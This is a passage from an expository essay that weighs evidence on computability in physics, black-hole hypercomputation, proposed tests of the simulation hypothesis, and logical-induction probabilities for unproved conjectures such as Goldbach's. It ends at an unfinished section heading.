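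The evidence is the Bell experiments and the success of theories that rule out such messages. Running the protocol without receiving a message would prove little, because there is no known limit on the number of rounds Bob needs. The evidence also does not refute Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic but has random, unknowable starting conditions, so no program calculates the results.

Other versions of the argument start with uncomputable inputs. *Causality* (2016) and *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) show that if the inputs are incompressible and nobody can signal, the outputs are uncomputable even for someone who knows the inputs. Laboratories can produce correlations strong enough for this result. But a defender of reading A will deny that anyone has incompressible inputs. Bendersky and colleagues avoid this objection because Alice and Bob need only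 computable sequences in their version.

Reading A could still be true in one case. If a single program runs the whole world, it also produces Alice's and Bob's choices, and it could coordinate those choices with the outputs so that no message ever gets through. This is logically possible, but it would look like a conspiracy, because the choices and outputs would have to be coordinated in every Bell experiment, however the experimenters chose their inputs.

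### Looking for the hidden program

In work from around 2000, Schmidhuber predicted that apparently random events, such as radioactive decays, probably come from a short pseudorandom generator, because he considered a history without a short description very improbable. He suggested looking for the generator in the data.

Finding a short program that reproduces apparently random data would greatly increase the odds of Schmidhuber's hypothesis. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits reproduces a record of 10,000 bits from radioactive decays. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of that length or shorter. If we spread the hypothesis's probability evenly over them, the record has a probability of more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ under the hypothesis, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ under a fair coin. The likelihood ratio is therefore more than 2⁸⁹⁹⁹, enough to outweigh prior odds of one to 10¹⁰⁰. This calculation already allows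 for a search through all the short programs. The program would also predict the next decays, which anyone could check.

Failing to find the program has much less effect. If someone thinks that past searches had a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the failure of those searches multiplies the odds of Schmidhuber's hypothesis by 0.9. A good generator can be impossible to identify even for someone who knows its design, because a 256-bit starting value, for example, could be any of about 10⁷⁷ numbers.

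A program for radioactive decays would make reading A more probable but wouldn't establish it, since other observations might still involve chance. A program for the results of Bell experiments would be more surprising, because Alice and Bob could use it to send messages faster than light unless it also fixed the inputs.

### Computers near black holes

Reading C, the claim that no physical device computes more than a Turing machine can, is threatened instead by the unusual spacetimes described earlier, in which an observer can receive the result of an endless computation after a finite wait. Physicists call them Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes how a computer in such a spacetime could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and send a signal if it finds one.

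The best-known design uses a rotating black hole. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. In the equations of general relativity, such a black hole has an inner horizon inside its outer horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. The observer reaches the inner horizon in a finite time by her own clock, and by then she can have received every signal the computer ever sends. If reading C is true, the design must fail somewhere. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence comes from known and conjectured physics.

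Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum effects always interfere. A black hole slowly evaporates unless something keeps feeding it. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature would do this, but the computer would be in that radiation too. High-energy particles are rare at low temperatures, but over an infinite time the computer will almost surely meet one that destroys it. If it can survive energies up to E at temperature T, it lasts for a time that grows roughly as e^(E/T), which can be immense but is finite.

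A destroyed computer also sends no signal, so the observer would conclude that the program never stops, which is the answer she can't check.

Calculations suggest that the black hole's inner horizon is violently unstable, and a proposed principle of quantum gravity implies that it would burn up anyone who tried to cross it. A black hole with the maximum spin or charge has a temperature of zero, which would spare the computer, but its two horizons coincide, and the same principle implies that no one could cross them.

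Anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, is another Malament–Hogarth spacetime. There the computer accelerates towards the edge of space and signals back. Acceleration makes empty space appear warm (the Unruh effect), so the computer again eventually meets a particle that destroys it. Our universe does not appear to be of this kind, since its expansion is accelerating.

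Borsten and Kim also calculate how much an observer can gain in ordinary flat spacetime, where an accelerating traveller ages less than a computer that stays behind. Let α be the computer's elapsed time divided by the traveller's. If she can survive temperatures up to T for a time τ, then in natural units

ln α ≤ πTτ.

At room temperature, this would allow a factor of up to about e^(10¹⁴) in one second, if we ignore an acceleration roughly 10²² times Earth's gravity. The bound hardly limits practical speed-ups, but any finite factor yields only finitely many steps, which can't show that an arbitrary program never stops.

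An endless computation may also need unlimited memory. The Bekenstein bound limits a one-kilogram computer 10 centimetres across to about 10⁴² bits. A computer with fixed memory can't run every program correctly, however long it runs.

The case against these devices is strong but not conclusive. It relies partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, including some that rule out black holes kept from evaporating by conserved charges. Borsten and Kim also exclude observers made purely of information, who could travel as light and experience no time. Their results make reading C more probable, but how much more depends on how much we trust those conjectures.

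### What genuine randomness leaves standing

As in the earlier world of endless coin tosses, genuine quantum chance would count against reading A but not against reading B, the claim that a program can calculate the probabilities of observations. For the device that Agüero Trejo and colleagues used, quantum theory gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which any computer can calculate from the theory. If a careful experiment found 60 per cent where the theory predicts 50, physicists would have to correct the theory or find a fault in the device, but the result would not count against reading B, because 60 per cent is also computable.

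Reading C isn't affected either. Calude and colleagues call quantum systems physical "oracles" because their output is uncomputable, but a quantum generator, like a coin, gives a different sequence on each run. Connecting the generator to a computer doesn't help, because a computer with random input has zero probability of printing the list of all halting answers. Refuting reading C would take a device that gives the same uncomputable answers on every run, as a computer that survived forever outside a black hole would.

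## Experiments that look for a simulated universe

Reading D, the claim that the universe runs on a computer, predicts nothing by itself, because a flawless simulation looks the same from inside as an unsimulated universe with the same laws. Physicists who want to test the claim therefore add an assumption about how the simulation works, such as that it divides space into a grid or calculates only what somebody looks at. Together, the claim and the assumption can predict something that known physics does not.

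If the experiment finds nothing, though, someone who believes the universe is simulated can drop the added assumption and keep that belief. Wolpert concludes that such experiments can give partial answers at best.

### A grid in space

Physicists already simulate tiny regions of space. To study the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons, they replace space and time with a grid of points less than a femtometre apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton). The whole simulated region is a few femtometres across. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would notice if our universe were simulated in the same way. They assumed a cubic grid with the same spacing everywhere and the method that needs the least computation, without the corrections physicists now use to reduce errors from the grid.

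A cubic grid has preferred directions, so the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum depends on which way it travels. This effect is tiny unless the particle's wavelength is almost as short as the grid spacing, which requires enormous energy. The best particles for testing this are therefore the most energetic cosmic rays, which reach Earth from space.

Ordinary physics already limits the energy of these particles. Protons above a certain energy, called the GZK cutoff, slow down as they collide with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts the cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰. A grid also imposes a maximum energy, which is lower when the spacing is wider. Cosmic rays arrive with energies near the cutoff, so Beane and colleagues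 conclude that the spacing is at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres. Either value for the cutoff gives a limit within a factor of about four of that figure.

If the grid spacing is close to the limit, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should be skewed in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, the collisions keep the protons below the energies needed to show this pattern. At a given energy, the skew shrinks with the square of the spacing, so a grid ten times finer makes it a hundred times weaker. Many physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail at the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. With a grid that fine, the skew would be more than 10¹⁵ times weaker than with a grid at the limit.

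The number of cosmic rays falls off near the expected energy, but no observatory appears to have reported a cubic skew in their arrival directions. *The Search for Technosignatures* still describes this skew as something to look for.

Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, because the method of calculation they assumed would slightly change its magnetism. In 2012 the measured value differed from the theoretical one by about 3.6 standard deviations. On their assumptions, a grid can't explain this difference, because its spacing would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ femtometres. Two ways of measuring the strength of the electromagnetic force agree too closely for a spacing above about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ femtometres, and the cosmic-ray limit is stricter still.

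They think only the earliest simulations would use such a crude method. Better methods would remove the effect on magnetism but not the maximum energy. A simulator could also use a non-cubic grid, which should leave a different pattern in the cosmic rays, or a grid that becomes finer where more detail is needed.

### What a skew would do to the odds

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the search could tell us. Suppose that every simulation uses a grid and that one grid in 100 is coarse enough to produce a visible skew. The probability of a skew is then 0.01 if we are simulated. An unsimulated universe might also be a grid. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 and one such grid in 100 is coarse enough, the probability of a skew in an unsimulated universe is 0.00001.

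Seeing the skew would multiply the odds of a simulation by 0.01/0.00001, or 1,000. Not seeing it would multiply them by 0.99/0.99999, or about 0.99.

| Probability of simulation before | After a skew | After no skew |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.99% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.000099% |

A failed search only slightly lowers the odds that we live in a simulation, because even believers in a simulation did not expect it to succeed. If a hundred independent tests of this kind all found nothing, the odds would still be about 37 per cent of their starting value.

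The factor of 1,000 depends on how improbable natural grids are. If an unsimulated universe had a one in ten chance of being a grid, a skew would multiply the odds of a simulation by only 10. Observing more cosmic rays wouldn't distinguish a natural grid from a simulated one with the same spacing, because both produce the same pattern. Beane and colleagues mention that a background field pointing in a fixed direction could also cause a skew, although a cubic pattern would suggest a grid more specifically.

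### Rendering only what somebody observes

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) reject the assumption of a fixed grid. They assume that the simulating system has limited resources and saves work as a video game does, by calculating a scene only when a player could see it. The players are conscious observers and a laboratory detector is part of the game, so a result has to exist only when the information becomes available to an observer, not when the detector registers a particle.

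One proposed test uses the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and hit a screen. The hits build up into bright and dark stripes unless a detector records which slit each particle went through.

The simplest experiment Campbell and colleagues propose is to leave the detectors on but unplug the cables to the recorder. They predict that the stripes will return, because nobody can find out the routes. Standard quantum theory predicts no stripes, because each particle has still affected a detector. In another version, experimenters store the routes and the hits on separate USB drives, then destroy half of the route drives before anyone looks at the data. Campbell and colleagues predict stripes on exactly the hit drives whose matching route drives were destroyed.

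Stripes in either experiment would be strong evidence against standard quantum theory, and some evidence for rendering. I think they are very unlikely, because in interference experiments with large molecules, stray gas in the apparatus washes out the stripes even though no experimenter could recover the molecules' routes from the gas.

Campbell and colleagues' most elaborate proposal uses pairs of entangled photons. One photon hits a screen, and its twin carries the information about which slit the pair came from. An experimenter sees where the first photon lands and only then decides whether to record that information or erase it. Campbell and colleagues prove that the hits can't simply form stripes when she erases and a plain pattern when she records. In a striped pattern, about 82 per cent of hits fall in the brighter half of the screen's area, compared with 50 per cent in a plain one.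 If she recorded whenever the hit was in the brighter half and erased otherwise, the probabilities of the two cases would be 50 and 18 per cent, which add up to 68 rather than 100.

They treat every remaining outcome as a sign of simulation or as a paradox. A plain pattern regardless of what the experimenter decides would be "a strong indicator that this reality is simulated", and the absence of stripes at an earlier stage, where they expect stripes, would be a discontinuity in the rendering. But an experiment can't support a hypothesis under every possible outcome. The prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so if some outcomes raise the probability of simulation, others must lower it.

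Standard quantum theory predicts a plain pattern at every stage. Stripes appear only when experimenters sort the hits by which detector caught the twin. The two groups in which the route was erased have stripes offset by half the distance between stripes, so together they look plain. We should therefore expect a plain pattern whether or not anybody is simulating us. Campbell and colleagues had not performed this experiment in 2017, and no result appears to have come out since.

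### Weighing information

In an article on the website of the University of Portsmouth, the physicist Melvin Vopson proposes looking for the simulation's code. He assumes that a simulated universe contains bits of information everywhere, that these bits are the code, and that each one has a small mass. The formula for the mass of a stored bit is

m = kT ln 2 / c²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and c is the speed of light. The quantity kT ln 2 is the least heat that erasing a bit can release, according to a principle of Rolf Landauer's. Vopson's proposal is that a bit has an equivalent mass while it is stored.

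*The Information Catastrophe* (2020) gives this mass as 3.19 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms at room temperature, which makes a bit about 29 million times lighter than an electron. The bits on a terabyte drive would together weigh about as much as 150 hydrogen atoms.

Vopson's 2022 protocol would annihilate particles with their antiparticles instead of weighing anything. He expects this to erase the information inside them and release it as photons in a predicted range of frequencies. By the formula above, one bit at room temperature corresponds to 0.018 electronvolts, the energy of a far-infrared photon. An electron and its antiparticle, the positron, usually annihilate into two gamma rays of 511,000 electronvolts each. Vopson thinks the experiment can be done with existing equipment and has started a crowdfunding campaign, but no result appears to have come out yet.

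The prediction also depends on assumptions beyond the formula. *Estimation of the information contained in the visible matter of the universe* (2021) postulates that only stable particles with mass store information, but allows that other forms of storage may exist. According to *Physics of complex systems* (2022), the principle strictly applies only to classical digital memories at equilibrium, which excludes an electron about to annihilate.

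Vopson writes that detecting the bits "will prove the simulation hypothesis", but I don't see why it would. The argument for the mass of a bit comes from thermodynamics and relativity, and doesn't depend on anybody simulating us. If information has mass, the photons should appear in an unsimulated universe as well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The bits of a simulation's code would also have their mass in the simulators' world, not in ours, just as the code of a video game weighs nothing inside the game.

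Vopson also offers some existing physics as evidence, including the speed of light, which he compares to a processor's speed limit. But a slow processor would slow down everything in the simulation equally, including clocks and brains, so the inhabitants wouldn't notice.

He also describes a suggestion by the physicist John Barrow, who assumed that a simulation accumulates small errors which the programmer has to correct. We might notice the corrections as sudden changes in the constants of nature. The suggestion doesn't specify how large or frequent the changes would be, so constants that stay the same are hardly evidence against it.

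### The energy cost of a simulation

If nobody could run a simulation like our universe, reading D would be false whatever these experiments found. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) uses the link between information and energy to argue that nobody could. He considers simulations of the whole visible universe, of the Earth alone, and of the Earth at a low resolution that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, he finds that the energy or power required is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large.

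By Landauer's principle, erasing 10¹²² bits at the temperature of empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, releases at least about 3 × 10⁹⁹ joules. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield only about 10⁷⁰ joules.

Vazza concludes that a universe with the same properties as ours can't simulate ours, however advanced its technology, but accepts that a universe with very different physics might. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his paper in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an online article about that commentary, accepts that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one but argues that this doesn't affect Bostrom's basic premise.

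Vazza's result lowers the probability of simulation more for someone who thought the simulators' universe was likely to have physics like ours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person gives simulation a probability of 20 per cent and puts three quarters of that on outside universes with physics like ours. If Vazza is right, those 15 percentage points are ruled out, and the probability of simulation falls to 5/85, or about 6 per cent. If the person had put only a quarter there, it would fall to about 16 per cent.

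Vazza's argument doesn't apply if all the simulators are in a universe with unfamiliar physics, but then we lose the grounds for thinking that simulations are common. Bostrom's argument depends on how many simulations a civilisation could run, and we can estimate that only from the physics we know. A better reply to Vazza is that ancestor simulations need to include only what their inhabitants notice. His low-resolution Earth partly answers this, but he still requires the simulation to agree with what neutrino detectors record. A simulator might instead make up plausible readings when somebody checks, as long as the readings stay consistent.

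### The argument from undecidability

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that simulating our universe is logically impossible. Their argument has four steps.

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. It would be consistent and able to express arithmetic.

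2. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any such system leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues say that some of these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

3. A complete account of nature therefore needs something beyond the rules, a "truth predicate" that certifies the unprovable truths and that no algorithm can reproduce.

4. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave those truths out.

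They support the second step with results about undecidable questions in physics. For example, no program can decide whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next for every material with simple interactions between neighbouring particles.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse proving things about a process with carrying it out. No program can answer every question about how patterns in Conway's Game of Life will develop, but any laptop can run the game, because calculating the next step doesn't require answering those questions. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step depends on solving an undecidable problem. Such a process would be hypercomputation, which nobody has found in nature. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, another reply,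 also distinguishes limits on deciding questions about a process from limits on running it.

I think this objection succeeds. The undecidable questions concern infinite collections of systems, or behaviour over unlimited time, so their undecidability counts only against Copeland and colleagues' super-bold thesis. A world can violate that thesis and still be easy to simulate step by step.

The other steps have problems too. Faizal and colleagues define their truth predicate as something that no algorithm can reproduce and then assume that it operates in nature, which is what they needed to show. They also misstate a theorem of Chaitin's, claiming that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable. The theorem is about sentences of the form "the string s is complex." If s is a random string of a trillion bits, the sentence "s = s" is very complex but trivial to prove.

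Even if nature did contain uncomputable processes, their conclusion wouldn't follow, because a machine with a halting oracle might still run the simulation.

### Universes that simulate themselves

Wolpert asks which simulations are possible in principle, whatever the laws of physics. In the March 2026 version of his paper, a universe changes in discrete steps and consists of a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings have finitely many states, but the computer's memory can grow without limit. Wolpert uses "physical Church–Turing thesis" to mean that a program can calculate the state of the universe at any later time from its initial state. This thesis is close to reading A and differs from reading C, which concerns only what devices can compute. His "reverse" thesis is that the universe can run any program if it starts in the right state.

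He proves that a universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the physical thesis. The proof is fairly simple, because a program can calculate the second universe's future and the first universe can run any program.

Wolpert's more surprising result is that a universe satisfying both theses can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation, even though this seems to require an endless series of computers simulating computers. By comparison, *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) says that a computer can simulate the rest of its universe without contradiction if the simulation leaves out the computer.

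His proof uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any procedure that calculates something from the text of a program, there is a program that calculates the same thing from its own text. Here the procedure takes a program and the initial state of the surroundings, and calculates the state of the whole universe one hour after the computer starts running that program. So there is a program that calculates the state of the universe one hour after its own run starts. Its text is finite, so the computer never needs an infinite description of itself.

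The simulation must take longer than the hour it describes. If the computer had finished by the end of the hour, its memory at that moment would contain a complete description of both the surroundings and that same memory. Such a description would be too long to fit in the memory. This method therefore can't predict a universe's future from inside that universe.

The delay also explains why simulations inside simulations don't go on forever. Suppose the computer takes ten hours to simulate one hour. At the end of that simulated hour, the simulated computer has simulated only six minutes of its own universe, and the computer inside that one only 36 seconds.

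Wolpert points out that a computer could meet his definition of self-simulation by doing nothing for an hour and then copying down the state of its surroundings. He considers preventing this by sealing the computer off once it has read the initial state of its surroundings, but it could still count until the hour is over and only then start to calculate. Self-simulation in his sense can therefore amount to little more than reconstructing the past.

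Wolpert argues that if we were in such a universe, no experiment could show whether we were the people running the computer or the people inside it. Universes could also simulate one another in a loop. Kipping's calculation assumes a single base reality above all the simulations, which a loop would not have.

These results concern logical possibility, and Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets the conditions. His model is deterministic, so it doesn't cover genuine quantum randomness, and he acknowledges that cosmology might rule out a computer able to run every program. The proof of self-simulation only needs the computer to run one particular program, but even that might require more memory than the universe can supply. Vazza's energy argument doesn't conflict with these results, because Wolpert's computers need no energy.

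Wolpert also applies Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, if some computable functions have that property and others don't. It follows that no program can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. This doesn't support his inference that we can never be sure our universe isn't simulating itself accurately up to some date and inaccurately afterwards. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every universe, but we might still settle the question for ours. Similarly, no program solves the halting problem, but we can easily tell that the two-state machine that writes 010101… never stops.

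## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. Many mathematicians are almost sure that it is true, but the laws of probability don't allow them to express that confidence as a probability of, say, 99 per cent if a proof or disproof exists, even one that nobody ever finds.

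### Why a coherent reasoner cannot doubt a theorem

Suppose the axioms of arithmetic entail a statement S. Then S is true in every possible case where the axioms hold, so S must be at least as probable as the axioms. Someone who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of S, and must give S a probability of zero if the axioms instead entail that it is false. This requirement, that a coherent reasoner be certain of every logical consequence of what it accepts, is called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

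If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a finite calculation can prove that some even number is an exception, so the conjecture must have probability 0. If the conjecture is provable, it must have probability 1. An intermediate probability is therefore coherent only if the conjecture is true but unprovable. Even then, Gaifman's condition would require probability 1. The condition sets the probability of a universal claim equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases all hold, and the axioms prove each case.

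A coherent reasoner also can't learn anything from checking cases. The axioms entail that 100 is the sum of two primes (3 + 97), so the reasoner assigns this statement a probability of 1 before checking it. The check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the reasoner's probabilities unchanged.

### Relaxing the requirement

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this problem in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that people need not give a logical truth a probability of 1 until they know it is logically true. The betting argument for coherence arguably supports no more than this. Someone who sells tickets for 0.98 that each pay 1 if a provable statement is true will lose 0.02 on every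 ticket, but neither he nor the buyer can tell that the loss is certain until one of them knows of a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with proposing, in 1950, weakening the coherence requirement for limited reasoners. In *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004), Gaifman sketches a rigorous way to assign such probabilities and emphasises that they change with context.

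Thinking can change the probability a person gives to a mathematical statement, even if she learns nothing new about the outside world. Near 10¹⁰⁰, about one number in 230 is prime, so a person who has done no calculations might give a randomly chosen number of that size a 0.4 per cent probability of being prime. If she then finds that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, the probability rises to about 1.6 per cent. A coherent reasoner would have started with a probability of 0 or 1.

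These proposals explain when a person may be uncertain but, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, not which probabilities she should assign before she finds a proof. Their answer, logical induction, extends de Finetti's betting game to gamblers with limited computing power.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction works as follows.

1. Each day, a slow process publishes a finite list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish everything provable from the axioms in at most n characters.

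2. A market sets a price for a share in each sentence. Like de Finetti's ticket, a share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day.

3. Traders see the prices and place orders to buy or sell. Each trader is a strategy that a program produces, and the program may run for longer each day, but only up to some fixed power of the day's number.

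4. To value a trader's shares, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys basic logic and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

A logical inductor is a computable market that no such trader exploits. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader can buy a share every day. It risks only what it spends before the theorem appears, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards.

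Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one. A trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, pays 5 dollars for shares that are worth at least 10 dollars.

Prices that no trader can exploit must anticipate the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. For example, traders should buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise. If they switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price stops the trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices, so a trader that shifts from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single one, adding more each day,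 and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. They prove that this produces a logical inductor for any set of axioms that a program can list.

### What the market concludes

The price of each sentence approaches a limit, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limit is $1 for every provable sentence and $0 for every refutable one. Prices reflect useful patterns long before they settle. For example, if no quick method predicts certain very late digits of π, the sentence "this digit is a 7" trades at about 10 cents for each of those digits until the market can calculate the digit.

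If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, the limit of its price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The limit can't be 0, because a trader with 1 dollar could then exploit the market. The trader would spend 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, another 25 when it fell below 25, and so on. Each purchase would buy at least one share, so as the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect unlimited shares for at most a dollar. Because nobody can refute the sentence, there would always be a permissible labelling in which every share paid out.

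Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on how simply the sentence can be described. If k is the length in bits of its shortest description, and the axioms don't refute it, then

limit price ≥ C × 2^(−k),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If the axioms don't prove the sentence, the limit is also at least this far below 1.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the market's price for it will never approach 1, although the price of each separate case will. The limiting prices violate Gaifman's condition because they leave some probability for an exception that is not an ordinary number. The priors over sentences that Hutter and colleagues constructed satisfy the condition, but according to Garrabrant and colleagues, no program can even approximate those priors.

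### Uncomputable sequences

The market can also price predictions about observations if we represent the observations with symbols that do not appear in the axioms. The limit price of any finite record is then at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff probability, so every computable sequence keeps a positive probability.

The converse is false. No program can compute a labelling of every sentence of arithmetic as true or false that is consistent with the axioms. The Solomonoff prior gives the set of all such labellings a probability of zero, but the limit of the market gives it a positive probability. The positive probability follows from a more general theorem. If a program can list infinitely many statements that are jointly consistent with the axioms, the limit gives a positive probability to all of them being true.

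A program can list the statements "the nth answer is 'stops' if and only if program n stops" for every n. The theorem therefore gives a positive probability to the hypothesis that the box in Dai's story is a halting oracle. The Solomonoff prior excludes this hypothesis.

This does not guarantee a positive probability for the list of correct answers, since no program can generate that list. If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, the market still assigns some probability to each answer an oracle might give. When the box answers "never stops", the market's probabilities may change for claims about the program as well as claims about the box, much as in Chow's question about the consistency of set theory.

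### Why there is no useful speed of convergence

These theorems concern limits, or what happens after some unspecified day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets every price on the 23rd day to zero. The same holds for changes to any finite number of days. One logical inductor could therefore price Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents today and another at 2 cents.

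No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could, and take the sentence "program 512 stops". If the program stops, running it proves the sentence, so the limit price is 1. If it never stops, axioms that prove only truths can't prove the sentence, so the limit is lower by at least C × 2^(−k). We could then solve the halting problem by waiting until the price was close enough to its limit to distinguish the two cases. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* notes that a different scheme for learning arithmetic has the same problem.

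Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements in the long run, but it doesn't settle what probability anyone should give Goldbach's conjecture now.

### Checked cases and expected exceptions

People who relax logical omniscience can ask whether checked cases support a conjecture. If the conjecture is true, every check must succeed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by the probability that a false conjecture would have shown no exception so far. Suppose someone gives the conjecture a probability of 50 per cent before the checks. If a false conjecture would have had a 90 per cent chance of failing by now, the successful checks raise that probability to 91 per cent. If the chance of failing was only 10 per cent, they raise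 it to 53 per cent.

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ (Baker, *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, 2024). A rough calculation suggests that a chance exception would have appeared early. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, about one number in 43 is prime, and an even number can be split into two parts in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. If primes were scattered at random, both parts would be prime in about one split in 1,850, or roughly 10¹⁵ splits. The chance that no split works would be about e^(−10¹⁵). Larger numbers have more splits, so the expected number of exceptions beyond the checked range would be less than 1 divided by a number with 400 trillion digits.

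By the same calculation, the expected number of exceptions beyond 10,000 is already below 10⁻²⁰. Checks beyond that point are useful mainly for testing the assumption that primes behave randomly enough. That assumption can fail badly. Applied carelessly to odd numbers, the calculation also predicts that every large odd number is the sum of two primes. But one of the two primes would have to be 2, so most odd numbers are exceptions, including 27, because 25 is not prime. Nobody knows of a similar obstacle for even numbers, but there could be an undiscovered one. The 10⁻²⁰ figure leaves out that possibility, so it greatly overstates how sure anyone should be that there are no exceptions.

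### Conjectures that failed beyond the checked range

The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Gauss checked that the estimate was too high up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always is. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved that li(x) − π(x) changes sign infinitely often. The lowest known region where π(x) is larger lies near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, and *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether a lower one exists. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* finds at least 10¹⁵⁴ successive whole numbers near there that violate Gauss's conjecture.

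Checks gave so little warning because the effect that produces the exceptions grows extraordinarily slowly. In Littlewood's theorem, π(x) exceeds the estimate by amounts proportional to

√x × ln ln ln x / ln x.

The factor √x / ln x is also roughly the average amount by which the estimate is too high, so whether the estimate can become too low depends on ln ln ln x. This grows only from about 1.2 to 1.9 between x = 10¹⁴ and x = 10³¹⁶.

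Mertens's conjecture failed in a similar way. Each whole number gets a score of 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the total score up to x, so M(10) = −1. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897, on numerical evidence, that M(x) never goes outside the range from −√x to √x. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 by showing that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for some x.

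Nobody has found a specific x that violates the Mertens conjecture. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) reports that |M(x)| stays within 0.571√x for x up to 10¹⁶. In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) show that the first exception is at most about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits.

| Conjecture | No exceptions up to | First exception |
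|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's | 4 × 10¹⁸ | none known |
| π(x) is always below li(x) | at least 10¹⁴ | at most about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |
| Mertens's | at least 10¹⁶ | at most about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |

The 10¹⁴ in the table comes from *An asymptotic upper bound on prime gaps* (2015). Nobody could tell from the numbers of checked cases that the first conjecture is safer than the other two. But a random model distinguishes Goldbach's conjecture from Mertens's. If coin tosses determined the scores of +1 and −1, the total would cross Mertens's limits infinitely often, with probability 1, whereas the random model of primes predicts practically no further exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture. The coin-toss model correctly predicts that exceptions to Mertens's conjecture exist, but it predicts them too early, since a random walk would very probably have crossed the limits long before 10¹⁶.

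### Baker's argument about small numbers

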